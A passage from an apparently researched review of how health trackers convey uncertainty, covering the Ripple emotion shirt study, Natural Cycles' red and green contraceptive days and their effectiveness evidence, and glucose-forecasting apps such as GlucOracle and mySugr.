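The interviews that followed the workshop, with 16 of the students, were about designing with ambiguity, not about using the resulting designs. Most of the students had found designing this way hard. One said that design schools "teach you the exact opposite", and another had struggled with "dosing ambiguity" so that the user got something of value. The team behind DanceSuit admitted it had been completely lost. It had at first treated a sensor glove's lack of clear measurements as a defect to fix, the attitude the workshop was meant to challenge.

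The students also found it hard to give up control. In their final presentations, several teams described an ideal user who understood the display at once and reflected on her life exactly as they had planned. Di Lodovico and colleagues saw that this contradicted the aim of leaving the meaning open, which requires a designer to accept that some people will find a harmful meaning, or none.

The workshop shows that students can turn Gaver and colleagues' ideas into a range of concepts, but not that the concepts would benefit anyone. The students received course credit, and their teachers assessed how well they had applied ambiguity, so they had little reason to conclude that a plain number would be better. Di Lodovico and colleagues did not test the designs with users, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the devices would help or harm people. The benefits they list, such as greater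 autonomy and self-awareness, come from earlier studies of other devices.

### A shirt designed to invite doubt

One of those earlier studies, *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018), tested the central hope of this tradition, that people will question a display if it doesn't claim authority. The study followed from a finding about MoodLight, a lamp whose colour depends on two people's skin conductance. Howell and colleagues found it surprising that none of the lamp's users had asked whether the light represented their inner state accurately, and they wanted to build something that people would question.

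Ripple is a shirt with three pinstripes on the upper left sleeve. When the wearer's skin conductance rises suddenly, the stripes fade from dark grey to white, then return to grey one by one over about nine minutes. Howell and colleagues gave wearers plenty of reasons to doubt it:

- Skin conductance rises with pleasant and unpleasant excitement alike, and the stripes don't distinguish between them.
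- The algorithm is deliberately crude, so sweat from exercise can also set it off.
- The threads change colour with heat, which means that warm sunlight can turn them white and a cool breeze can prevent a change.
- Two buttons in the shirt let the wearer trigger a change or cancel one.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 41 wore Ripple for between 8 and 20 hours over two days. All but one took part with a friend, housemate or spouse. A researcher told them that the stripes responded to "various kinds of excitement" and explained the effects of sweat and temperature. The participants kept a diary of when the stripes changed and when they had expected a change that didn't come, then talked to the researcher again afterwards.

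The shirts often prompted the open-ended reflection that Howell and colleagues had hoped for. Alva's shirt changed while she and her husband, Brant, were discussing a house move (wearers' and partners' names are pseudonyms). She attributed the change to stress, and they talked about how he sometimes suggested that she stop feeling stressed, which they both knew didn't work. Agustin saw his shirt's stripes change during an infuriating call to his internet provider. He had thought of emotions as intangible, and was struck that his anger affected his body.

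Participants attributed some of the shirt's changes to cycling rather than to feelings, and considered whether sunshine or a cold morning had affected the threads. Two study partners, Jia and Kanav, found no pattern linking the stripes to their feelings. But Howell and colleagues report that participants rarely questioned the shirt's connection to their feelings. The researchers had designed the shirt so that wearers could cite the temperature to deny that a change was emotional, but they saw nobody do this.

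### "I have no feelings"

Reactions were more troubling when the stripes stayed grey. Erika's shirt did not change for the first hour, and she thought, "Oh my God, I have no feelings." When it finally did, her husband, Jed, told her that according to the shirt she had some emotions, and she said, "Yes! I have emotions!" Jennifer kept asking her housemate whether her shirt was changing. She had always thought of herself as not very emotional, and the lack of changes reinforced that belief.

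Both women had misread the shirt. Its stripes respond to sudden excitement, so a person who is content, sad or calmly in love may see no change all day. Skin also responds more readily in some people than in others, which makes comparing two wearers close to meaningless, but several participants did it anyway. Alva felt left out when Brant's stripes kept changing over lunch, and pressed the button to set off her own. Brant pressed his to turn the display off. In almost any pair, one shirt will change less often than the other, so if people treat the changes as a measure of feeling, its wearer will seem to feel less.

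The worry had also come up with Hint, an earlier colour-changing shirt. In *Biosignals as Social Cues*, Howell, Devendorf and colleagues (2016) asked pairs of friends to wear it while they talked. One father was holding his crying baby and feared that his unchanging shirt showed a lack of empathy for his child.

Ripple did not specify which feeling a wearer had, but the researcher's introduction had already linked the stripes to excitement. Participants interpreted changes as anger, stress or the pleasure of watching Olympic gymnastics, and few considered that a change might mean nothing. Hollis and colleagues had found that specific labels on the same kind of signal altered the emotions people reported. Ripple's label was much looser, but some people still deferred to it.

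Howell and colleagues did not show that ambiguity made people more deferential, because they had no group with an ordinary stress score, which might have worried Erika just as much, or more. They chose a few episodes to examine closely and did not count how many wearers had each reaction. The diary's questions about every change may also have encouraged participants to look for links between the stripes and their feelings. The study lasted only two days. Over a month, a wearer might see Ripple turn white on enough hot afternoons to become more sceptical, or might stop looking at it.

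### When doubt leads to reflection

Users can be unsure about their data even when their device isn't ambiguous. For *The Role of Uncertainty as a Facilitator to Reflection in Self-Tracking* (2020), Alqahtani, Jay and Vigo interviewed people who tracked themselves and found that uncertainty could be a barrier to reflection, as designers usually assume, but could also trigger reflection and help it along once it had begun.

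Suppose a woman remembers a busy day, but her wristband has recorded only 3,000 steps. Her doubt may lead her to give up on the device. Or she may go back over the day and remember that she pushed a pram all afternoon, so her arm hardly moved. She then learns about both the wristband's weaknesses and how she spent her time. Alqahtani and colleagues suggest that trackers should help users reconstruct what they were doing and take account of what they expected to see. The second suggestion resembles the proposal that period apps let users log their mood before showing a forecast.

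These findings give the tradition some support, since they come from users and show that doubt can be productive. They also point to a problem with very open displays, such as a glowing pendant, which give the wearer nothing definite to disagree with. The woman with the pram began to think because a definite number clashed with her memory. The lamp owner began to think because the app and the lamp conflicted, and the period-app user looked for other causes when her mood didn't match the forecast.

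Ambiguity may also prompt reflection through curiosity. One Ripple wearer said that a change she couldn't explain was "more of a mystery", and that this made it more fun. But the fun can fade, and people who find no answer may stop looking. Nobody has compared how often users reconsider something after seeing a vague display, a definite one that is sometimes wrong, and a definite one shown with its error record. That comparison would test the tradition's main claim more directly than another prototype could.

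### Effort, confusion and decisions

Only 22 people in these studies lived with an ambiguous display, 17 of them for two days and five for four months. The other arguments for such displays, including all the benefits of Umbra and the 11 workshop concepts, are based on what designers expect or infer from other devices. The objections rest on equally few users, though some of the objections don't need experimental evidence.

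Ambiguous displays take more effort to read than a date, because users have to learn what a colour or a knitted texture means. Designers reply that they intend this effort, since a person has to think about herself to work out what her data mean. Di Lodovico and colleagues cite research in which people gradually adapted to such displays and developed their own ways of reading them. The evidence from the lamp is mixed. One woman began to notice parts of her cycle that she had ignored, but four of the five participants never adjusted colours they could have changed in a minute. People will put in the work if they are curious about themselves, but many only want to know when to expect their next period.

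Confusion seems to be a smaller problem than the designers' critics might expect, at least for emotions. Jia and Kanav found no pattern in Ripple's stripes, and Howell and colleagues do not report that this troubled them. Erika had a clear interpretation, but it was wrong and made her unhappy. A short note could have prevented this, such as "The stripes can't show calm feelings, and some people's skin rarely sets them off." It would rule out one harmful interpretation and leave the others open. A wearer can hardly make good use of her freedom to interpret a signal without knowing what the sensor can't detect, though some designers might see such a note as giving up part of the ambiguity.

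Di Lodovico and colleagues warn that other people who see a woman's data on a necklace or a wall may also misread it, projecting their own assumptions onto it and drawing false conclusions about her. Keeping the key hidden protects the wearer's privacy, as it did with the parents-in-law, but it also leaves her friends free to guess what the display means. The lamp's owner could decide whom to tell, but a woman wearing Ripple at work has less control, especially once one colleague knows what the stripes are for.

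Most ambiguous displays don't help with decisions, and their designers rarely claim that they do. Tylstedt and colleagues' call to embrace uncertainty still assumed that a period app would give estimates, whereas Umbra gives none. The five women with the lamp kept their apps for dates and used the lamp for everything else. A single product could do both, with a range of dates for the next period and an open space for moods, since no sensor or average can determine what the user feels.

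Whether that division is suitable depends on how much harm a wrong reading would do. Uwave's magnetic peaks might interest a healthy person curious about how lunch affects her glucose, but they would be a poor guide for someone deciding how much insulin to inject. A woman who uses her cycle data to avoid pregnancy also has to act on what she sees, by deciding whether to use a condom that night. If she can interpret a colour as she likes, wishful thinking could sway her decision.

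## Natural Cycles: turning an uncertain forecast into a daily instruction

The Swedish contraceptive app Natural Cycles shows its users a coloured circle each day to tell them whether they need protection to avoid pregnancy. A green circle contains the words "Not fertile" and a red one "Use protection", which means using a condom or another barrier, or not having sex. The circle does not show a percentage or a range.

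Natural Cycles' daily instruction reflects the uncertainty in its forecast. The app marks more days red when a woman's ovulation is harder to predict.

### From temperatures to colours

The user takes her temperature when she wakes, or wears a device that records it overnight. She also logs her periods and can add ovulation test results. *Fertility awareness-based mobile application for contraception* (Berglund Scherwitzl, Gemzell Danielsson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the algorithm uses these data to estimate the day of ovulation, the length of the cycle and its two phases, and the average temperature in each phase. The algorithm also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and assigns green days cautiously. A woman with regular 28-day cycles who ovulates on day 14 is fertile from day 9 to day 14, but the app would show her red days from day 6 to day 16. Natural Cycles calls the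 extra days a safety margin.

Temperature rises only after ovulation, so it can confirm that the fertile window has closed but can't predict when it will open. Green days early in the cycle therefore depend on the user's past cycles. According to Natural Cycles' *What are Red and Green Days*, the app shows green at this stage only if she is unlikely to ovulate in the next five days. Red days then continue until her data confirm ovulation. If she ovulates late, she gets more red days, whereas a calendar app would show the window as closed on the expected date.

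New users get fewer green days because the algorithm has little data about them. Natural Cycles told the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, that green days averaged 38% of the first cycle, 47% of the second and 49% of the third. The app also predicts colours for the days ahead, but new data can change them, so the company tells users to check the current day's colour every day.

People trying to conceive use a separate mode with a graded scale, in which a deeper red means greater fertility, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. In 2018 the scale included a level called "uncertain". For these users, a wrong forecast means a missed chance to conceive rather than an unwanted pregnancy, and it helps to know which of several fertile days is best.

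### A threshold for unequal mistakes

A couple may have an unwanted pregnancy if the app shows green on a fertile day, and they use a condom or abstain unnecessarily if it shows red on an infertile one. Natural Cycles keeps its exact rule secret, so the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that missing a fertile day is 50 times as costly as one needless warning, and let *p* be the probability that today is fertile. Showing green has an expected cost of 50 × *p*. Showing red has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*), because the warning is needless only if the day is not fertile. The app should show red when

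50*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

It should therefore tell a woman to use protection even on many days when she is probably not fertile.

At a fixed threshold, greater uncertainty produces more red days. The table assumes that the day of ovulation follows a bell curve centered on day 14.

| Standard deviation of ovulation day | Red days | Number of red days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 to 16 | 10 |
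| 2 days | 5 to 18 | 14 |
| 3 days | 3 to 20 | 18 |

The true fertile window lasts six days in every row. Temperature readings can shorten the run of red days. If they confirm by day 16 that the woman in the last row has ovulated, days 17 to 20 turn green.

An instruction can therefore be much more reliable than the ovulation date it is based on. In July 2026, the FDA published the company's test results for its newest algorithm. The algorithm detected ovulation and placed it within two days of the date given by hormone tests in 88.9% of cycles. In the rest, about one cycle in nine, it missed ovulation or was off by more than two days. Yet the app marked 99.4% of fertile days red. It did so by showing green on only 48% of days, which leaves about 15 red days in a 29-day cycle, including nine when the user isn't fertile.

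Natural Cycles' *Comparing pregnancy risk in period-tracking methods and regulated digital contraception* analysed 540,000 cycles. Predicting a six-day fertile window from period dates alone, with no margin for error, labelled at least one fertile day as safe in almost 7 out of 10 cycles. Adding temperature reduced this to 4 out of 10. The company calculates that its app cuts the risk of pregnancy per cycle by 98% compared with the calendar method, but it predicted this figure without counting actual pregnancies. The comparison also favours the app, because a calendar method that marked 15 days instead of six would have missed fewer fertile days too.

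### Why a percentage might lead to worse decisions

If the app instead displayed "5% chance that you are fertile today", many users might take that as safe. If sex on a fertile day has a 20% chance of leading to pregnancy, the risk from sex on this day is 1%. A couple who took that risk on four days in each of 13 cycles would have a 41% chance of pregnancy over the year (1 − 0.99⁵²). A daily percentage doesn't show how the risk adds up. A fixed rule applies the same limit every day, even when the couple has no condoms.

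Users can also misunderstand percentages or choose too lax a threshold, as some of the women who tried the OvulaRing prototype did. The colours seem easier to understand. For its 2018 application to the FDA, Natural Cycles asked users why they had reported no protection on red days. Only 2% hadn't known that red meant fertile, according to the FDA's summary, republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. 47% were in fact using withdrawal, 19% were knowingly taking the risk and 17% were trying to conceive.

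This evidence is indirect because none of the Natural Cycles studies compared the colours with a percentage. Some women might do just as well with the percentage.

### What one threshold for everyone leaves out

Women differ in how much they mind an unplanned pregnancy. One who would be fairly happy to have a baby might consider a missed fertile day only 10 times as bad as a needless warning, which puts her threshold at 9%. Another, who couldn't get an abortion, might consider it 200 times as bad, which puts hers at 0.5%. If their ovulation varies by two days, the first woman should have 12 red days and the second 16. The common rule gives both women 14, which is two too many for the first and two too few for the second. The FDA advises women against using the app if a pregnancy would seriously endanger their health.

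A bigger loss may be that the red label doesn't show how much the risk differs between red days. A day with a 3% chance of being fertile looks the same as one with a 90% chance, though a couple might be content with a condom on the first but prefer to abstain on the second. The app gives users an ovulation date, from which they can work out roughly which red days are riskiest, but they have to think of doing so.

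A user also can't tell whether the company set the threshold in her interest. Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues found that women with fewer than 50% green days were 41% more likely to stop using the app, so a looser rule could keep more customers but cause more pregnancies. A regulator can check for this with data from thousands of cycles. An app could also offer a stricter setting to women who want one, without showing any percentages.

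### How often users become pregnant

Researchers usually measure contraceptive failure with the *Pearl Index*, the number of pregnancies per 100 women who use a method for a year. The *typical-use* figure includes couples who ignore red days. *Perfect use* means following the instructions, so its failures come from days wrongly marked green and from condoms or other protection failing on red days.

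The main results come from the 2016 study, the FDA's 2018 summary, *Perfect-use and typical-use Pearl Index of a contraceptive mobile app* (2017), and the US study *Contraceptive Effectiveness of an FDA-Cleared Birth Control App*.

| Source | Women | Typical use | Perfect use | Wrong green days alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues | 4,054 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Perfect-use and typical-use Pearl Index of a contraceptive mobile app* | 22,785 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
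| FDA summary on Innolitics | 15,570 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| *Contraceptive Effectiveness of an FDA-Cleared Birth Control App* | 5,879 | 6.2 | 2.0 | – |

In the FDA's data, days wrongly marked green caused fewer than one in ten of the pregnancies. Most of the others probably resulted from sex on red days, without protection or with protection that failed. In the 2016 study, 51% of the women who became pregnant had logged unprotected sex during the fertile window of that cycle, and 3% had logged protected sex. When the researchers surveyed users, 67% said they used protection on red days, 20% said "sometimes" and 13% said "no". A more accurate algorithm would prevent few of the pregnancies that result from sex on red days, except perhaps by giving couples fewer red days to put up with.

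The risk also depends on the user's history. Women who had used hormonal contraception in the 60 days before starting had a typical-use rate of 8.6, compared with 5.0 for women who had not used it for a year. *Reliability of Cycle Applications for Pregnancy Planning and Contraception* (Rabe and Ehlers, 2025) cites rates of 3.5 after condoms and 8.1 after the pill. One explanation is that former condom users are already in the habit of using protection. The colours cannot show a user this difference or how the risk accumulates. Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues estimated from their data that 53% of women would become pregnant within ten years of use.

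The evidence has serious weaknesses. The data came from the company's own users, and company researchers did the analysis for the 2016 study. *Assessment of menstrual health status and evolution through mobile apps* notes that at least one of the app's founders was an author of each early effectiveness study. Rabe and Ehlers rated the research on Natural Cycles as low quality, citing manufacturer funding, conflicts of interest and inconsistent calculations. The effectiveness studies had no randomised comparison group.

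Many women also left before the studies could establish whether they were pregnant. In the 2017 study, an estimated 54% stopped using the app within a year. Even if every woman with an unknown outcome had been pregnant, the typical-use rate would rise only from 7.0 to 9.8 in the 2016 study and from 6.5 to 7.9 in the FDA's data. The perfect-use figures are less dependable. The 2016 study divided the ten pregnancies after wrong green days by all the time women spent using the app, including time when they didn't follow the instructions. This understates the risk for a couple who had unprotected sex on every green day.

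Some women in the contraceptive mode may not have been using it as contraception. *Fertility and digital technology*, based on interviews with 24 British users, reports that some had chosen that mode to build up data before trying to conceive.

### The Stockholm abortions and the "highly accurate" advert

Of the 668 women who sought an abortion at one of Stockholm's largest hospitals between September and December 2017, 37 had reportedly been relying on Natural Cycles, according to Digital Health's *Swedish authorities complete assessment of Natural Cycles app* (2018). The company told Fortune (2018) that more unintended pregnancies were "an inevitable reality" as its user base grew. This is true of any contraceptive, and it is impossible to tell from 37 cases whether the app was failing more often than promised without knowing how many women were using it.

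Sweden's regulator, the Medical Products Agency, obtained monthly figures from the company to find out. The agency's *The assessment of Natural Cycles is completed* lists 676 unwanted pregnancies in Sweden from January to June 2018, with a Pearl Index between 6.6 and 6.9. These figures imply about 20,000 active users, so 37 abortions in four months at a large hospital were not surprising. The agency concluded that the app was performing as described in its certification documents, but made the company state the risk of pregnancy more clearly in the app and its instructions.

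In 2018 the ASA ruled that a Facebook advert was misleading because it called Natural Cycles a "highly accurate" contraceptive. The company cited 99% effectiveness with perfect use and 93% with typical use. The ASA replied that the typical-use figure was the relevant one, because users had followed the instructions perfectly in only 9.6% of cycles. It added that this figure was much worse than that of the most reliable methods, such as implants. The ASA accepted that the app could work as birth control. A woman who knows about the 7% annual failure rate may accept it, but the phrase "highly accurate" gave readers of the advert no reason to ask how often the app fails.

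### What the FDA requires, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA authorised Natural Cycles in August 2018 and created a new category for contraceptive software. Makers of software in this category must test its effectiveness in the people who will use it and show that users can follow the directions without help. The labelling must state that no contraceptive is 100% effective, that users need other protection or abstinence on the days the app specifies, and that certain factors, which it must list, can make the information less accurate. It must also summarise the study results and compare the app's effectiveness with that of other contraceptives. The Natural Cycles label also states that a woman can become pregnant even if she uses the app perfectly.

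These warnings appear in the manual, messages and pop-ups, but the green circle reads only "Not fertile". The company's help page says the app shows green only when the algorithm is "certain", which the app's failure rates contradict. Still, leaving warnings off the main screen is easier to defend here than in an ordinary period app, because a user who never reads them still gets the extra red days.

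According to Innolitics, FDA records listed the app as available both on prescription and over the counter by March 2025. The July 2026 clearance made a larger change by adding machine learning to the algorithm, though users still see the same two colours. The new model estimates the probabilities of ovulation and menstruation, and another component selects either its output or the older statistical algorithm's for each user and cycle. The company developed and tested the model using data from more than 900,000 users, and the model does not change with use.

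The share of fertile days wrongly marked green fell from 0.74% to 0.58%, or from about one day every 23 cycles to one every 29. The FDA would have accepted a slightly worse result, with up to one additional wrong green day in just over six years of use. But the test did not count pregnancies, and it excluded cycles in which women conceived, where a wrong green day may have mattered most. Also, 88% of the users tested had regular cycles.

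The same clearance lets the company connect new wearables without applying again, provided they pass tests agreed in advance. In November 2026 it launched an updated wristband in the United States that measures temperature and heart rate overnight (Siddiqui, 2026, *Natural Cycles NC Band 2 takes on the Fitbit Air*). It also launched its first smart ring, though not in the US (Cooper, 2026, *Natural Cycles updates its cycle-tracking wearable*). The potential market is large. In 2022–2023, 7–8% of US contraceptive users aged 18 to 44 relied on fertility awareness methods of any kind (University of Utah Health, 2026, *Use of this birth control method has doubled in Utah*).

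### Living with red and green days

Many users say the app encourages them to think about their bodies, even though it gives them a plain instruction. Ciolfi Felice, Søndergaard and Balaam (2023), in *Analyzing User Reviews of the First Digital Contraceptive*, collected 3,265 reviews from Google's app store, without funding from the company. They used software to identify common topics, then read the most representative reviews closely. Users wrote that they had begun to notice patterns in their moods and energy, and that they compared what they felt with the app's graphs. The app shows temperatures, past cycles and statistics alongside the colours, so users can interpret their data if they want to, without having to work out for themselves whether a day is safe.

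Some users disagreed with the app about their cycles. One woman felt pain when she ovulated and confirmed the day with a hormone test, but the app put ovulation on another day and she wanted to correct it. Another, who had regular 38-day cycles, complained that the app was too slow to recognize them as normal for her. Such users may well be right, but if a woman could turn a red day green because she felt sure, the rule would not protect her on the days when she was wrong.

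In the reviews, users also described having to be "disciplined" about measuring their temperature, and some saw green days as the reward. One reviewer logged unprotected sex on a red day and found it strange that the app, which normally sent plenty of messages, gave no warning. Since most pregnancies don't come from days wrongly marked green, a prompt about emergency contraception at that moment might help more than improving the algorithm further.

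About three quarters of the reviews gave the app five stars, but people who review an app are not a random sample of its users. Ciolfi Felice and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Park and colleagues held design workshops with 14 users and found that the users' feelings about the app had become mixed over time.

Users with irregular sleep, such as parents of small children and people on night shifts, had particular trouble taking comparable temperatures each morning. A self-employed reviewer with an unpredictable schedule stopped using the app after two years, saying it had "literally no benefit for those of us who fall outside the 'norm'". When the data are too poor to confirm ovulation, the rule assigns more red days, which is safe but of little use to someone who wants to know when she can do without a condom. Overnight sensors remove the need to take a temperature on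 waking, but a parent who is up three times a night may still record temperatures too erratic to give her many green days.

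## Glucose forecasts for people with diabetes

Someone with diabetes who gets a glucose forecast at lunch can measure the result by mid-afternoon, and can check another forecast after dinner. A woman who uses Natural Cycles can't check its forecasts this way, because she never sees the ovulation that her red and green days depend on. If experience can teach people how far to trust a health forecast, it should do so with glucose forecasts.

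People with diabetes struggle to keep their blood glucose within a healthy range, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). In type 1 diabetes, the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose, so people inject it or wear a pump. In type 2, the body responds poorly to insulin, and many people manage it with diet and tablets. High glucose does most of its damage over years, but low glucose can quickly leave a person confused or unconscious. Some people test a drop of blood from a fingertip a few times a day. Others wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that sends a reading every few minutes.

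### Predicting the effect of a meal

The simplest personal model predicts how much a meal will raise someone's glucose by multiplying the grams of carbohydrate by the rise each gram usually causes in that person. Suppose the model's initial estimate is 1 mg/dL per gram. For someone at 120 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, it predicts 180 two hours later. The actual reading is 210, a rise of 1.5 per gram. The model shouldn't change the estimate all the way to 1.5, because the user may have misjudged the portion or moved less than usual. If it raises the estimate a third of the way, to 1.17, it will predict 190 the next time the user eats the same meal at the same starting glucose.

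GlucOracle, an app that Columbia University researchers developed for people with type 2 diabetes, applies this principle to a fuller mathematical model of how the body handles glucose. It uses data assimilation, as weather forecasters do. According to R&D World, each new meal and glucose reading updates the model, which gradually fits the individual better.

Such a model doesn't necessarily need laboratory tests. In *Personalized glucose prediction using in situ data only*, Singh, Toumi and Salathé (2025) studied more than 1,000 people and found that their best model of glucose after meals required only past glucose and a timed record of food. But people often misjudge portions. If the user enters 60 g for a meal that contains 80 g, the forecast in the example will be 23 mg/dL too low, even if everything else is right.

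### Why the error grows with time

BeaGL, a research app for people with type 1 diabetes, makes an even simpler forecast. In *Enabling trust and agency in predictive glucose alerting*, Venugopalan, King and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the last 30 minutes of CGM readings and extended it by 15 minutes. If glucose has fallen steadily from 130 to 100 over those 30 minutes, the line predicts 85.

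The same line, extended further, reaches 70 mg/dL after half an hour, 40 after an hour and an impossible −20 after two hours. The effect of any error in the slope also grows with time. If the true rate of change differs by 0.5 mg/dL per minute, the forecast is off by 7.5 after 15 minutes and by 60 after two hours. More sophisticated models can forecast a curve instead of a straight line, but they still can't predict a snack or a run for the bus.

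Researchers report accuracy separately for each *horizon*, the time between the forecast and the moment it refers to. *GLYFE* (2020), a benchmark of models for type 1 diabetes, tested horizons of 30, 60 and 120 minutes and found the longer ones especially difficult. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* evaluated almost seven million forecasts made for users of a commercial app, of which 0.44% fell outside the clinically acceptable range at 30 minutes and 2.51% at 60. At these rates, an app that issues a forecast every five minutes would make about one unacceptable 30-minute forecast and seven unacceptable 60-minute forecasts a day, though these probably come in clusters.

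Companies can also make accuracy sound better than it is by choosing a wide margin. One Drop, which sells a diabetes app, announced that its forecasts were within 50 mg/dL of the actual value more than 90% of the time at 60 minutes and more than 80% at 120 minutes. By that measure, a forecast of 115 mg/dL counts as accurate whether the actual value is 65, a low that needs treatment, or 165, which needs none.

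Forecast accuracy also varies between users, which an average does not show. *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction* tested eight models on data from 128 people with type 1 diabetes and found that errors tended to be larger for those who spent less time in the target range, who have the most to gain from a forecast.

### GlucOracle and the choice of a meal

A user of the GlucOracle app photographs her meal, roughly estimates its nutritional content and enters a fingerstick glucose reading. According to Columbia Magazine's *New App to Help Diabetics*, the app starts predicting her post-meal glucose levels once it has a week of these records.

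*Personal Health Oracle* (Desai and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot test with two groups. Participants in the first were members of an online diabetes community, who knew a lot about the disease and were comfortable with technology. Those in the second came from a poor community where diabetes was common, literacy was low and few people had much experience with apps. Both groups engaged with the forecasts and found them useful for adjusting their current meal and planning later ones.

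A forecast can help a user choose between portions even if it is quite inaccurate. Under the simple model above, two cups of rice, about 90 g of carbohydrate, would raise her glucose from 120 to 225 mg/dL, and one cup would raise it to 173. Both figures may be 30 too low because she slept badly, but the smaller portion is still the better choice. Errors are riskier when she is choosing an insulin dose, because the dose depends on the figure itself and too much insulin causes low blood glucose.

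The pilot supports the modest conclusion that people with little technical experience can make use of a personal forecast. It tested whether people found the forecasts useful, not whether their glucose improved. Desai and colleagues concluded that the right time, form and focus for a forecast were still open questions.

*Pictures Worth a Thousand Words* (2018), an earlier study by the same team, explored the form of these forecasts in focus groups with 13 participants. Participants relied on rules of thumb and tended to react to problems rather than plan ahead. The designs that worked combined familiar metaphors with words, numbers and colours, and conveyed a sense of authority. Designers of ambiguous displays try to avoid that authority, but it may help someone deciding whether to eat a second cup of rice, provided the forecast is reliable enough to justify it.

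*Effects of a Novel Blood Glucose Forecasting Feature on Glycemic Management* (Imrisek, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a One Drop study, examined glucose forecasts for people with type 2 diabetes. HIT Consultant reports that people who received forecasts logged their glucose more often and had lower average glucose after 12 weeks, and that more frequent logging explained part of the difference. The researchers all worked for One Drop. Because they used existing records, the forecast users may have been more motivated to begin with. But if forecasts work partly by giving people a reason to log, even a rough forecast could help.

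### Arrows, lines and bands

Many people with diabetes already use a kind of forecast, because most continuous glucose monitor (CGM) apps have an arrow showing which way glucose is moving. According to the diabetes podcast The Glucose Never Lies, glucose technology for people who inject insulin has long consisted of the current reading and a 15-minute trend arrow. Some apps also warn of an approaching low.

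People can misread even these familiar displays. For *Multimodal dataset on glucose interpretation, treatment decisions and smartwatch visualisation*, Kongdee, Parsia and colleagues (2026) showed 17 people with type 1 diabetes and 10 carers mock-ups of common glucose screens and asked them what each screen meant and what they would do. The scenarios included an alert that glucose would fall to a dangerous level within 20 minutes. Measured against British clinical guidance, participants scored below 40% for interpretation. Treatment decisions, which the researchers also collected from 86 people in a survey, scored below 22%. Yet 75% reported high confidence in managing their diabetes.

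These scores probably exaggerate the problem. Participants got no credit for anything they failed to mention, even if they would have noticed it in real life. The patients' average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous two or three months, was 6.7%, which is good control for type 1 diabetes. People who made wrong treatment decisions four times out of five would be unlikely to achieve that. Still, the gap between participants' confidence and their performance is a concern for anyone planning to add a forecast to the same screen.

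Explaining glucose displays in plain words seems to help users. The survey was originally an experiment that compared the usual screens with screens that also had a written explanation of the number, graph, arrow and alert. *Glucose interpretation meaning and action* (2025) reports that the text improved treatment decisions. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care*, a review of interview studies, participants, including some doctors, preferred colour coding and graphical summaries to dense text. The two findings may be compatible, because a short sentence beside an arrow is not dense text and people may not read their preferred display most accurately.

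None of these studies compared a single forecast line with a band of possible values. The best recent evidence on bands comes from hospital staffing. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners used charts of forecast care demand and staff absences, with prediction intervals drawn as bands. They could pick out the days that needed action but did badly on questions about uncertainty, because they confused the width of the band with the forecast's peaks and troughs. A short explanation didn't solve the problem. Someone who made the same mistake with a glucose chart would think the forecast was least certain at its peak after lunch, when it is least certain at the latest time shown.

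Earlier research had found that people could understand such bands without any explanation, so the question isn't settled. People with diabetes would also see their chart many times a day, so they might learn through practice what the nurses didn't learn from a note. The nurses still identified the days that mattered, which suggests that people can still use a forecast when a band is added.

Whether a user needs to act on a forecast depends on the glucose levels it covers as well as the width of its band. If a forecast ranges from 100 to 170, she has nothing to treat, but if it ranges from 55 to 85 she may need to eat, even though the band is less than half as wide. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) accounts for this by checking whether a model's stated uncertainty rises with the clinical risk of its errors. In one example, actual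 glucose crossed the threshold for a high about half an hour before the predicted value did. The researchers argue that an app should warn users about errors that could affect treatment.

### How commercial apps present the error

Roche's commercial app mySugr displays a band around its glucose forecast. Accu-Chek's *Explore predictions with the mySugr app* explains that the app shows its best estimate for the next two hours as a line of dots, surrounded by vertical green bars that get longer as the forecast gets less certain. The company warns that actual glucose may still fall outside the bars, but its explanation doesn't say how likely that is. A user whose reading lands outside can't tell whether this should happen one time in five or one in fifty.

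The company also translates the uncertainty into advice. It labels forecasts for the next 45 minutes "high accuracy" and says users can act on them, after considering whether to wait. It labels later forecasts "moderate accuracy" and advises users to watch and prepare, but not to act immediately. Like the safety margin in Natural Cycles, this advice gives users some protection from the uncertainty even if they never look at the bars. Unlike Natural Cycles, mySugr also shows users the bars.

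The app pauses its forecasts for 20 minutes after the user logs carbohydrates or insulin, while it updates the prediction, and stops them when glucose is already low so that the user can concentrate on treating it. Accu-Chek also lists what the app can't take into account, including planned meals and exercise, alcohol, stress and illness. The list is useful because the user knows about these things. Someone about to go swimming, for example, has good reason to expect a lower reading than the chart shows.

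Other products give less indication of error, at least in their makers' descriptions. Noom's *Glucose Forecasting Feature* describes a score and a three-hour curve for each meal, based on its nutrients and on personal details such as age and weight. In Diabettech's *Beyond Snaq-qing. Digesting your glucose patterns*, a reviewer tried Snaq, an app that estimates glucose after a meal, and couldn't find anywhere to enter an insulin dose. For someone who injects insulin at meals, the missing dose could matter more than any error in the food estimate. Experimental systems may add a written explanation instead of a range. *GlucoAgent* (2026), which forecasts glucose from varied personal information, includes a prompt for exactly one final prediction and a short reason. A plausible reason may make a forecast more convincing even if it doesn't make it more accurate.

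The mySugr app also has a bedtime warning, Night Low Predict, which estimates the risk of low glucose over the next seven hours. The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* describes a 2026 study of 249 adults and 8,158 nights, in which the odds of a low were 20% lower on nights when people used a feature of that name. If lows would otherwise occur on 10% of nights, this reduction would bring the figure to about 8%. The study was observational, so some of the difference may exist because people checked the forecast on nights when they were being careful anyway. If they checked it mainly on risky nights, the benefit would be larger than it looks.

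A second study used simulated patients and found that acting on the forecasts cut the time spent with glucose below range by 2.9 percentage points, or about 42 minutes a day, and cut low-glucose alarms by 67%. These results depend on how the researchers assumed people would respond to the forecasts. Neither study tested whether showing the uncertainty contributed anything.

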